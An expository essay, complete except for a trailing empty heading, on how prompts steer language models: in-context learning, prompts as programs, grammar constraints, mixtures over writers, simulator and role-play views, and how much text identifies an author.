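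Later work with flipped labels also makes the difference between large and small models less clear. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with little more than a billion weights improved at flipped classification tasks as they saw more examples. By contrast, the small models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) matched the flipped labels on only about 52% of film reviews, barely better than chance. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed far more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona, as we would expect if it had already learned personas in training but not the flipped labels.

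In small artificial experiments, researchers choose all the training tasks, so they know exactly which tasks are new to the network. Suppose a network trains only on the rules y = 2x and y = 3x, and then gets a prompt with the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10). A network that can only retrieve known tasks will pick the closer rule, y = 3x, and answer 9 for x = 3. One that learns the new rule, y = 5x, from the prompt will answer 15. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the first retrieval-based in-context learning and the second true in-context learning.

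Retrieval is the better strategy during training. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the optimal solution to the training problem is to treat every prompt as one of the training tasks. A network that reached this optimum would therefore only do task location, and networks can handle new tasks because they fall short of it. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that as the linear rules used in training became more diverse, networks switched from handling only rules like those in training to handling all linear rules. Text from the web is extremely varied, so large language models have plausibly passed a similar point for many simple patterns, but experiments on networks that only do linear arithmetic can't establish this.

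Prompts can also supply facts and rules. For the test *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write or collect 500 documents whose contents were largely missing from training text, such as the laws of an invented country. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models they tested, solved 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks. In a check without the documents, a model solved less than 1%, so nearly all the successes must have depended on information in the prompt.

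The scores, from February 2026, are low partly because a response has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages about 17 items. But many failures came from ignoring what the document said. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve elaborate methods gave limited gains over simply putting the whole document in the prompt.

Reynolds and McDonell said that GPT-3 was often not learning from the examples in its prompt, and "often" still seems right. For a familiar task, a prompt mostly selects an ability the model already has. A prompt can also define something new, but less reliably than a program can, because a computer that can run the program will apply the new definition every time.

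### Prompts as working software

Many prompts are now part of larger programs. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) reproduces one that tells a model to pick a link from a list of Google results, choosing a reputable site with the data needed to answer a question. The surrounding software fills in the question and the search results each time, much as a program passes arguments to a function. In *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), Liang, Lin and colleagues count a prompt as a program if it accepts variable inputs and a model carries it out within an application, so a one-off question to ChatGPT doesn't qualify.

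Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers who had written such prompts. Two years earlier, in *PromptMaker*, Jiang, Olson and colleagues (2022) studied 11 designers, engineers and other staff at Google who were using prompts to try out product ideas. Both groups were small and described their own experience, but they mentioned many of the same difficulties.

One difference is that a programming language has a definition that settles what a line of code should do, while the effect of a prompt depends on the model. One of the Google participants found that "The sentence that uses the word word would be:" worked well, with the blank filled in, but "Use the word word in a sentence:" did not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the first was closer to patterns in the training text. A developer in the later study said that a minor change of model version "broke almost everything". Another asked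 for explanations of code that a sixth grader could understand, and they came out too long. Adding that sixth graders don't really like reading made them shorter. This makes sense if we imagine a person writing for such readers, but the developer could not have looked it up in a programming manual.

A prompt's output is also hard to reproduce exactly, even at temperature 0, when the program always takes the most likely token. Computers round their numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can depend on which other users' requests the machine is processing. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model continuing a recipe after the words "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything after that word may change.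 They cite experiments in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by more than ten percentage points between runs. Engineers can remove this variation, but the model then runs somewhat more slowly. Joshi and colleagues argue that keeping the distribution of answers the same is usually more important than making each answer identical.

Combining prompts also causes trouble. Programmers build large programs from functions they can write and check separately. Developers split long prompts into chains of smaller ones, but Liang and colleagues found that the pieces affect one another. Two changes that worked well separately could work badly together, "for unexplainable reasons", as one developer put it. Even within a single prompt, adding requirements sometimes made the model disregard earlier ones.

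When a prompt fails, there is no error message. A compiler rejects a program with a missing bracket, but every text has a continuation distribution, so a language model will continue any prompt, including a badly written one. GPT-3 failed this way when it continued a translation question with rows of underscores. Developers told Liang and colleagues that they missed being able to pause a program and inspect each step, and several resorted to changing their prompts at random. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' study often couldn't tell whether a change had helped or they had just been lucky.

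That leaves testing, which is difficult when nobody can say precisely what a good answer is. One developer started with three or four cases by hand and later moved to between 50 and 100. Even 50 cases give only a rough estimate. If a prompt handles 80% of all requests correctly, its score on 50 randomly chosen ones will usually fall between about 69% and 91%, so a five-point improvement is easy to miss. Some developers had another model grade the answers, but one of them estimated that about a tenth of the failures it reported were grading errors.

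### How much the wording matters

Changes to a prompt that a person would barely notice can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as the spacing, capitalization and punctuation between fields. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model differed by 76 points between two formats for the same task. The problem persisted in larger models and after instruction tuning.

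Some of this sensitivity may come from how the answers are marked. In 2025, Andong Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including members of the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates. Strict marking schemes often rejected correct answers because of their phrasing. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning instead, the scores varied much less between templates.

Newer models are therefore probably less sensitive to prompt changes than raw scores suggest, at least on questions with a clear answer, but these changes still affect them. Joshi and colleagues report that models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often failed on a paraphrased or reordered version. Liang and colleagues expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve, but they expect details of wording to keep mattering because natural language is ambiguous to any reader.

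### Grammars and prompt compilers

Developers who need an answer in an exact format can enforce it during sampling by writing a grammar, a set of rules that defines the permitted texts. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted text, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If the model finishes before it reaches its length limit, the result must fit the grammar.

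Suppose a prompt describes a trial in nineteenth-century Scotland, where a jury could find the accused guilty or not guilty, or find the case "not proven". The developer's grammar allows only "guilty" and "not guilty". Treat each word as one token, and suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability without the grammar |
|---|---|
| "not proven" | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| "guilty" | 0.30 |
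| "not guilty" | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.20 |

With the grammar, the first word must be "not" or "guilty". Rescaling gives "not" a probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and "guilty" 0.375. After "not", the only permitted word is "guilty". The program therefore always returns either "not guilty" or "guilty", but the grammar does not ensure that the verdict is true.

The grammar has even changed which verdict is more likely. Without it, "guilty" was three times as probable as "not guilty". With it, "not guilty" comes out 62.5% of the time, because it receives much of the probability that "not proven" had. A developer could easily avoid this with these two short answers by calculating the probability of each complete answer and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, which would give "guilty" 75%, but the method is impractical when there are millions of long answers.

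LMQL, which researchers at ETH Zurich introduced in 2022, is a programming language with such constraints built in. A developer writes ordinary prompt text with blanks for the model to fill in, adds conditions on the blanks, and can use loops and branches between them. LMQL turns many of the conditions into limits on which token the model can generate next. The loops and branches run as normal code, so they do have a fixed meaning.

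DSPy, which Omar Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates prompt writing. The developer specifies the inputs and outputs, such as a question and an answer, and supplies some sample cases and a way to score the results. The system tries different instructions and examples and keeps a combination that scores well. Its creators call this compiling, but an ordinary compiler is supposed to preserve a program's meaning, while DSPy searches for whatever works best on the samples. If an old prompt stops working on a new model, the developer can run the search again. A good score on the samples doesn't guarantee that the prompt will work on a new case.

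### What Turing completeness proves

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed list of rules. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. In the 2024 paper *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues proved that prompting is Turing complete in the following sense. There is a single transformer (the type of network behind most language models), with fixed size and weights, that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt.

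Qiu and colleagues prove this by choosing the network's weights by hand so that it acts as an interpreter. The prompt encodes a machine's rules, and the network writes out the computation step by step before giving the answer. The proof shows that the transformer design allows a prompt to be a program in the full sense. It doesn't show that training on web text produces such weights, or that a prompt in English would work. It also assumes that the network can write as many steps as it needs, with numerical precision that increases for longer computations.

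In the same year, Dale Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a system prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and checked that, at temperature 0, the model correctly applied each of 2,027 rules for rewriting text. Those rules are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine if the model's output is repeatedly fed back to it as input. The result is about a trained model that people used, although it depends on the model never making a mistake over a very long run. But a lookup table with 2,027 entries could do the same job, so we can learn little from the result about how the model will handle an ordinary request.

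Neither result shows how to find the prompt for a given purpose. If some procedure could produce exactly the condolence letter that the user's grandmother would write, Qiu and colleagues' network could follow it, but somebody would first have to know the procedure and write it into the prompt.

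## Why does a prompt yield what anyone might write, not what one person would?

Reynolds and McDonell noticed while using GPT-3 that it continues a prompt in the ways any person could. This also follows from elementary probability and from how developers train language models. The derivation shows how much the model's continuations differ from a given person's, and for which prompts there is almost no difference.

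### Averaging over writers

Take the prompt "The best thing about living here is" again. Suppose 100 documents in a model's training text open with these words, and three people wrote them all. A, who loves eating out, wrote 50 and continued 30 of them with "the food". B wrote 30 and continued 3 that way. C wrote 20 and continued 4 that way. Altogether, 37 of the 100 documents continue with "the food", so a model that matches its training text gives those words a probability of 0.37.

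The general formula is

p(continuation | prompt) = Σ p(writer | prompt) × p(continuation | prompt, writer),

where Σ means adding up over all the writers. Each writer has a weight, p(writer | prompt), which is how likely it is that this person wrote the prompt. The formula multiplies the weight by the probability that this person would continue in the given way. Statisticians call such a weighted average of distributions a mixture, so this one is a mixture over writers. In the example, it gives

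0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.37.

None of the three people writes "the food" with a probability of 0.37. If B is the target person, the model writes those words nearly four times as often as she would.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, but they average over what they call author states, which include the speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals as well as their identity. B on holiday and B after a bad day at work are then separate entries in the sum. This covers both the writer's identity and the writer's situation, the two parts of Reynolds and McDonell's warning.

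The weights depend on how much text like the prompt each person produced. A counts for more than B because A wrote more documents with this opening, whether or not A is typical of other writers. If all three writers counted equally, the probability of "the food" would be (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.30. Training doesn't weight writers equally, and a person who posted every day for ten years takes up far more of the training text than one who posted twice. Developers also change the weights when they decide how much of each source to include. A grandmother who wrote all her letters on paper isn't in the sum, and a model can only approximate her from people who wrote somewhat as she did.

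### Why training favours the mixture

The table gives the average training loss over the 100 documents for several ways of predicting whether "the food" comes next. The loss is in bits, so the logarithms are base 2 instead of natural.

| Probability given to "the food" | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1, as B would write | 1.32 |
| 0.6, as A would write | 1.11 |
| 0.2, as C would write | 1.06 |
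| 0.37, the mixture | 0.95 |
| Each writer's own probability, with the writer known | 0.77 |

A model that always predicted what B would write would imitate B perfectly but do worst of all. Training would push its probability up towards 0.37. To get below 0.95 bits, the model would need information about who wrote each document, which the prompt doesn't provide. Lacking that information adds about 0.18 bits, the difference between 0.95 and 0.77.

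This cost is also the average gap between the model and the three writers. The usual measure for such a gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a person's distribution P and a model's distribution Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) ÷ Q(x)),

where the sum runs over everything that could come next. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It measures how many extra bits of loss the model pays, on average, for predicting this person's text with Q when P was the right distribution. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so the order matters.

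To keep the sum short, count only two outcomes, "the food" and anything else. For B, the divergence is

0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.37) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.63) ≈ −0.19 + 0.46 = 0.27 bits.

For A it is 0.16 bits and for C 0.10. Averaging the three with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.18.

We get the same number if we calculate how much we learn about the writer from the next words. Suppose the model samples "the food". Of the 37 documents that continue this way, A wrote 30, B wrote 3 and C wrote 4, so the weights become about 0.81, 0.08 and 0.11. Uncertainty about the writer, measured as the sum of p × log₂(1 ÷ p) over the three weights p, falls from 1.49 bits to 0.89. If something else comes next, the weights become 0.32, 0.43 and 0.25, and uncertainty rises slightly, to 1.55 bits. Since "the food" comes next 37% of the time, the average uncertainty afterwards is 0.37 × 0.89 + 0.63 × 1.55 ≈ 1.31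 bits. The next words therefore give us, on average, 1.49 − 1.31 = 0.18 bits of information about who is writing.

The two figures agree for any weights and probabilities because both calculations average the logarithms of the same ratios. For example, A is 0.6 ÷ 0.37 = 1.62 times as likely as the model to write "the food", and seeing "the food" multiplies A's weight by the same factor, from 0.5 to 0.81.

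There is no gap between the model's distribution and one person's when everyone would write the same thing. After "The capital of France is", nearly all writers continue with "Paris", so the model's distribution is close to each of theirs, and a reader can learn almost nothing from the answer about who gave it. This is one reason prompts work much better for tasks with a settled answer than for reproducing a person. The gap is largest on questions that people answer differently, which are usually the ones that interest someone who wants a particular person's answer.

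### What a model can learn about a writer

When a text contains clues about its writer, a model can reduce its loss by using them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across documents from one speaker, such as traits, values and style. Because these stay the same, inferring them makes the rest of the speaker's text easier to predict. Training therefore encourages a model to spread its probability over many writers when the prompt is vague and to concentrate it on one when the prompt reveals the writer.

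But ordinary training encourages this only within a single document. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, point out that developers usually shuffle documents and process each one independently, so the model gets no sign that two posts are both B's. Soni and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and trained it further on about 890 million tokens from some 118,000 authors. They joined each author's texts, ordered by date where they knew it, so that the model predicted each word from what the same person had written before.

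They then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity for eight tasks, such as predicting a review's star rating or a blogger's age. When given the author's other texts, the new model beat the ordinary Llama working from single documents on all eight tasks, though by only half a point on film reviews. On tweets about topics such as abortion, the score for identifying the author's position rose from 64.3 to 67.1.

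The ordinary Llama gained much less from the same extra text. Adding an author's other writing lowered its scores on all six tasks that concerned an individual document, but improved its predictions of the author's occupation and age. So a model trained in the usual way may have trouble applying what one document shows about its author to that author's other documents. These results come from classifiers, so they don't show how well either model would write in an author's voice.

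### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

The mixture account is hard to check on web text because nobody knows the true weights. Andreas made a small world in which they are known, with simple propositions, such as "cats are mammals", and an encyclopedia whose authors disagree about them. Type A authors believe one set of propositions and type B authors believe another. (These types are unrelated to A and B above.) Type O authors believe everything in both sets, even propositions that contradict each other. The three types are equally common, and each article has one author, who writes only what they believe.

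Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long, and trained a language model on them. The model was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary called its hidden state. Nothing in the articles indicated what type of author had written them.

When Andreas sampled new articles from the trained network, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with a type B author, and 36% only with a type O author. The formula predicts a third of each, so the network had learned the weights quite well.

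The network had also learned to infer the author's type from the text. A simple classifier correctly identified the type from the network's hidden state at the fifth token for 98% of articles it had not seen before. This is probably close to the best possible accuracy. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, one in sixteen type O authors will by chance draw all of the first five propositions from the same set. These authors make up 1/48 of the total, and even a perfect reader would mistake them for type A or B, scoring 97.9%.

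Andreas then used the hidden state to control the network. When started from the average state for type A articles, it generated type A propositions 89% of the time and type O propositions the rest of the time, though it had not been trained to be controlled this way. Researchers can do this in a toy world with three types of author, where they know which articles to average. A user writing a prompt can't set the hidden state directly, and real authors don't fall into three types.

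The experiment shows how single samples can be coherent when the set of samples is not. About two-thirds of the network's articles could each have come from someone with consistent beliefs. But a type A article may contradict a type B one, because each continues a different author's views. Someone who read only one article might conclude that the network had settled opinions about cats and elephants, when a second could easily show otherwise.

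The same happens when a prompt describes a person only briefly. Kang and colleagues say that conflicts between runs are not model errors in this case, because different people fit the description. They advise adding each new detail to the prompt before asking anything else, since the model has no other record of the person it described in the previous run.

A similar experiment with real text predates the toy encyclopedia. As Andreas recounts, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a language model in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. Like the encyclopedia's entries, the reviews usually make sense individually but disagree with one another about almost everything. One number in the network's hidden state indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. When the researchers fixed it at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.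 But that number represented only an attitude that millions of reviewers share, which is much less than it would take to represent an individual reviewer.

### Multiverses, simulators and role play

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes the same behaviour without starting from a formula. It calls GPT-3 a multiverse generator, an idea borrowed from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in its own branch of reality. If the program samples several tokens after a prompt and continues from each, it produces a tree of stories that share a beginning. Reynolds and McDonell built a writing tool that displays this tree and lets an author return to any fork and take another branch.

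Reynolds and McDonell give two reasons why the branches differ. The first is that a prompt never describes its situation completely, so some facts about the situation remain open. They call this interpretational multiplicity. For example, a reader halfway through a novel may not know whether the hero's mysterious mentor is good or evil, and the mentor will be good in some branches and evil in others. The second reason, which they call dynamic multiplicity, is that even a completely specified situation can develop in several ways.

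We can quantify the distinction using the example with A, B and C if we treat the writer's identity as the only thing the prompt leaves open. Of the 0.95 bits of uncertainty about whether "the food" comes next, 0.18 come from not knowing who is writing. The other 0.77 would remain even if we knew, because each writer's own continuations vary. So variation between runs doesn't show that a model has failed to imitate someone, since even a perfect imitation of B would write "the food" one time in ten.

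In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer Janus compared a base model to the laws of physics, which have no aims even though they govern the movements of people who do. In the same way, a base model (the simulator) determines how a text continues, and any beliefs or goals belong to the characters the text describes, which Janus called simulacra. On this view, it is a mistake to ask for GPT-3's opinion of a politician, because different prompts will produce characters with opposite opinions, and none of those opinions is more GPT-3's own than the others.

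Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied these ideas to chatbots. They wanted to use everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" about a chatbot without suggesting that it is a person. They first describe the chatbot as playing a role set out in the text at the start of the conversation. They then refine this by comparing it to an improviser who has been given only a line or two about the part, rather than an actor who has studied one character in advance. Many characters fit those lines, and each new line of the conversation rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues say that the chatbot maintains a superposition of characters, meaning a distribution over all those consistent with the conversation so far.

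Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this best with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. A human player would choose an object and stick to it, but they say the chatbot never chooses one. It generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, and every answer reduces the set of objects that still fit. If it has agreed that the object is man-made, smaller than a car and used for music, both a violin and a trumpet would still fit.

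They also suggest a way to check. The user gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names, say, a violin. The user then has the software generate that last reply again. Sometimes the chatbot will name a completely different object that fits all the answers equally well, which couldn't happen if it had settled on the violin at the start. (The test leaves open how lopsided the distribution is, because the violin could still come up nine times in ten.)

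*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), a classroom exercise based on Shanahan's example, draws a comparison with a "surprise version" of twenty questions described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. The other players secretly agree not to choose a word. Each may give any answer, as long as some word still fits all the answers so far. The guesser thinks there was a word all along, but the questions helped to create it.

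In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues add that the problem is easy to fix. The chatbot can write the object down, in notes that the user doesn't see or in code. The object is then part of the text that the model continues, so later answers can depend on it. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they reply, so they can already do this if the software keeps the note for later turns. The same fix works for a character. A model sticks to details about a person far more reliably when the prompt contains them than when it has to make them up again each time.

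These accounts described base models, or explained chatbots through the base models beneath them. Post-training gives a model a much more stable character of its own. Even so, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) still hold in *The Persona Selection Model* that models first learn to simulate many characters and that post-training then selects and refines one of them.

### Objections to the mixture account

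Critics have attacked both the idea that a model contains writers or characters and the idea that it reproduces them faithfully.

We got 0.37 by dividing 100 documents among three people, but the calculation would also work if we divided them by genre. If ten of the documents were restaurant guides that always continued with "the food", and the other ninety continued that way 30% of the time, the total would again be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. We could also describe the documents as the work of a single odd author who writes "the food" 37% of the time. A model's output is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to determine which description is right.

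This is a good objection to any claim that we can infer the writers from the output. Shanahan and colleagues make no such claim. They say they don't mean to imply that the characters exist as separate items inside the model, and that they only want useful vocabulary for its behaviour. To find out whether a model represents writers internally, we need experiments like Andreas's or the one in which a classifier identified *Guardian* journalists from a model's internal activity.

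The objection weakens the argument about a target person much less, because choosing the person also sets the division between what she wrote and what everyone else wrote. B has a weight of 0.3 and writes "the food" with probability 0.1. The others have a combined weight of 0.7 and write it with probability 0.49, so the model's probability is again 0.37. However we divide up the others, B's weight is still 0.3, and the remaining 0.7 pulls the model's prediction away from hers.

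Ryan Greenblatt's *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (2023) argues that words like "simulation" make people forget this averaging. Greenblatt gives the example of a prompt that begins a news story from New York about a sighting of the senator John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, Greenblatt estimated that an OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90% to the story being from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Even if the model assigned 100%, its prediction would still have to allow for different writers at the paper and different publication dates. Saying that the model simulates an author suggests one particular person, but its prediction covers everyone who might have written the piece.

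A commenter replied that they had always taken "simulation" to mean a distribution over possible worlds, which narrows as the prompt supplies more information. Greenblatt agreed that this was the correct reading of Janus's essay, but thought it didn't match the ordinary meaning of "simulation". They therefore disagree about terminology, and both accept that the model averages over many possible authors.

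Greenblatt's other criticism is more serious, because it concerns how well real models learn. A model can predict text very accurately and still generate text that no person would write. Suppose a model has one extra token that never occurs in its training text. At every step, the model gives this token a probability of 1%, and once the token has appeared, the model writes nonsense. On real text, where the token never appears, this flaw raises the model's loss by only about 0.0145 bits per token. But when the model generates a thousand tokens, the chance that the extra token appears is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%, so almost every long text will contain nonsense.

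No developer would build such a model on purpose, but small errors in an ordinary one can accumulate in a similar way. Greenblatt mentions that models often get stuck repeating themselves, but isn't sure that accumulated errors are the cause. Andreas gives a shorter example, in which a GPT-3 model continued a sentence about never having eaten grilled cheese before a mother's death by explaining that she "always made it for me when I was a child". Hardly any writer would contradict themselves so quickly, so a perfect mixture over writers would almost never produce this passage, and the model must have learned something less exact.

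How much less exact depends partly on how it is measured. Kang and colleagues reasoned that a model that has learned how people write should predict human text about as well as it predicts its own output. They tested seven base models, with between 7 and 24 billion weights, and their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and people's chats with AI systems. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, while the post-trained models predicted their own text much better than human text.

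This is encouraging for the mixture account of base models, but a model can pass the test without having the right probabilities. If a model gave "the food" a probability of exactly one half, either outcome would have a surprisal of one bit, whoever was writing. Human text and the model's own output would then have equal surprisal, even though the model's probability was wrong for all three writers. Kang and colleagues ran a second test that compares whole collections of human and generated replies, which is harder to pass by accident. They also acknowledge that base models sometimes produce replies that don't belong in the conversation, and that in long conversations the replies can stop matching a speaker's intentions.

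The formula describes what a base model would do if training had worked perfectly, and real models only approximate it. Their errors don't help someone who wants B's words, because they don't particularly tend to make the output more like her writing. If she wrote little, the model has probably also learned less about her than about A.

Another objection is that much of the training text has no single writer. Hundreds of people may have edited a Wikipedia article, and an editor has usually worked on a newspaper report. Weather records and server logs come from machines. Andreas concedes in a footnote that real training text includes text produced without any intention to communicate, and text from automated processes that have no intentions at all.

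The formula still holds if we replace "writer" with "whatever produced the text", so we can also give weight to a committee, a networked thermometer or a spam program. The prompt "The temperature at 6 a.m. was" could have come from a diary or a weather station, and the model gives some probability to what each would produce next. This makes the model's output even less like one person's, because some of the weight goes to sources that aren't people.

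A single writer doesn't have one fixed distribution either. Minder and colleagues note that someone may write formally at work and casually with friends, so we need to know both the persona and the situation to predict what the person will do. B's probability of 0.1 could be an average of 0.02 in letters to her landlord and 0.3 in messages to her sister. A prompt that names B without describing the situation yields an average over all her situations, so anyone who wants a model to write as B has to decide which one they mean.

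## How much must a prompt say to single out one writer?

A prompt is evidence about who is writing. After "The best thing about living here is", B has a weight of 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7 against the other two writers combined. Suppose instead that the prompt reads "Now that I have a dog, the best thing about living here is", and that B is eight times as likely as the others to write the extra words. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies her odds by eight, which gives 24 to 7, or a weight of 0.77.

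This kind of evidence is easiest to add up in bits, each of which doubles the odds. The dog provides three bits. We can use this measure to estimate how many bits a prompt would need to single out one person from everyone alive.

### Thirty-three bits

Picking one of two equally likely people takes one bit of information, one of four takes two bits, and one of eight billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 33 bits. A primer by the digital-rights group EFF shows that a few ordinary facts can come close to that total. One person in 365 has a given birthday, so knowing someone's birthday gives about 8.5 bits. In 2007, only 452 people lived in ZIP code 40203 in Louisville, Kentucky, so knowing that someone lived there gave 23.8 bits. Together, the two facts almost identify someone. *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* uses the 33-bit figure to explain why researchers could identify people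 from their browsing histories, credit card data and writing style.

The bits add up only if the facts are independent. Learning that someone is a Capricorn supplies 3.6 bits on its own, 1.6 if we already know they were born in December, and none if we know their birthday. Similarly, a prompt that mentions B's dog three times doesn't supply nine bits.

Suppose, for illustration, that each token of a prompt carries an average of 0.1 bit about who is writing. Then 33 bits take 330 tokens, or about 230 words. That gives the target person only roughly even odds, because among eight billion people we should expect about one other to fit the text equally well by chance. Raising the probability to 99% takes another 6.6 bits, for a total of nearly 400 tokens.

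Some writers can be identified from far less text than this. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column. It named her as the most likely author. At the illustrative rate, 125 words carry about 18 bits, enough to pick one of 250,000 equally likely people. That is far fewer than everyone alive, but a model gives some people higher odds than others from the start. The passage was plainly the start of a political column, and probably fewer than 250,000 people have many published columns in the training text.

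The rate also varies widely, even for one writer. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who fed the same model shorter and shorter passages to see when it would stop recognising her. It needed 1,441 words of one old piece of writing and 1,132 of an unpublished science fiction novel, but as few as 124 of the eulogy she gave for her mother.

### A bound on the gap

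We can now say how large the gap can be when the model isn't sure who is writing. Let P be the target person's own distribution and w the weight the prompt gives her. Let R be the distribution the model would produce if it were certain that she was the writer, and Q the one it actually produces. By the mixture formula, Q(x) is w × R(x) plus the other writers' contribution, which can't be negative. So for every text x,

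Q(x) ≥ w × R(x), and therefore log₂(P(x) ÷ Q(x)) ≤ log₂(P(x) ÷ R(x)) + log₂(1 ÷ w).

Averaging both sides over the texts she would write gives

D(P‖Q) ≤ D(P‖R) + log₂(1 ÷ w).

The gap is at most the model's error about the person plus a penalty for its uncertainty about whether she is the writer. The penalty is 1.74 bits if w is 0.3 and 33 bits if w is one in eight billion. The true gap is often much smaller. It was 0.27 bits for B in the original example, where the model's error about her was zero, because the other two writers also quite often write what she would.

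A constraining prompt raises w, which shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. If the model gives B a 0.3 probability of writing "the food" when the true figure is 0.1, a gap of 0.17 bits remains even if the prompt leaves no doubt that B is writing.

If the model's error about B is larger, a more constraining prompt can widen the gap. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that B writes "the food" with probability 0.7. When she has a weight of 0.3, the model's overall probability is 0.55 and the gap is 0.65 bits. If the prompt makes it certain that B is writing, the probability rises to 0.7 and the gap to 1.15 bits, because the model's predictions for the other writers no longer partly offset its error about her.

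Besides constraining the model, a prompt can supply a fact about B that the model lacks, such as that she has lost her sense of smell. This may reduce the error in the first term as well, which her name alone can't do.

### Predicting a text and generating one

The bound applies to a whole text of any length. Suppose a model has to predict a real text of 10,000 tokens by someone whose initial weight is one in eight billion. Not knowing who she is adds at most 33 bits to the model's loss over the entire text, or an average of 0.0033 bits per token. The increase is so small because each of her actual words gives the model more evidence of who is writing, and after a few hundred tokens most of the weight may already be on her. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, gives a bound of the same form, log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in a mixture and τ is the length of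 the context.

The model's error about her has no such limit. If it is 0.05 bits per token, it adds up to 500 bits over the same text.

When the model generates text, it conditions on its own words instead of the target writer's. Only a share w of the samples comes from its version of her, where w is the weight the model gives her. If w is 0.3, that is three samples in ten, and if w is one in eight billion, it is effectively none. As in twenty questions, the possibilities narrow only as the text grows, so a long sample can settle on the wrong writer.

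Letting the model write more doesn't improve the odds either, because its own output contains no information about which writer the user has in mind. In the original example, B's weight fell from 0.3 to 0.08 if the model wrote "the food" and rose to 0.43 if it wrote anything else. Those outcomes have probabilities of 0.37 and 0.63, so her average weight afterwards is 0.37 × 0.08 + 0.63 × 0.43 = 0.30, the same as before.

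Real models don't always follow this rule. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 artificial data whose order didn't matter, and had them generate more. On average, a model's predictions should have stayed the same. They did over short continuations but could drift over longer ones, a drift that Falck and colleagues call introspective hallucination. Long generated texts may therefore drift from a target person for reasons unrelated to evidence about who is writing.

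### Why an answer may not match the person's

Suppose we ask a model what B likes best about her town, and its answer differs from hers. Perhaps it hasn't identified her, and has answered as A or as a blend of people who write like B. If so, more identifying detail in the prompt should help.

A prompt may also single out the right person when the model has too little information about her. Saying "answer as B" in five different ways doesn't help in that case. The model needs more of what she has said or written, either in its training data or in the prompt.

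A mismatch may also arise because she varies from one occasion to the next, even if the model knows her very well. B writes "the food" one time in ten. If we compare one answer from a perfect imitation of her with one of her own, counting only whether each is "the food", they agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time. The other 18% aren't errors, and the gap is zero. To find out how much of a mismatch comes from this variation, researchers have to ask the same people again and measure their test-retest consistency.

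One can easily choose a score that hides all this. A model that never writes "the food" agrees with B 90% of the time, more often than the perfect imitation does, even though it gets her habits wrong.

### What the Bayesian theorems prove

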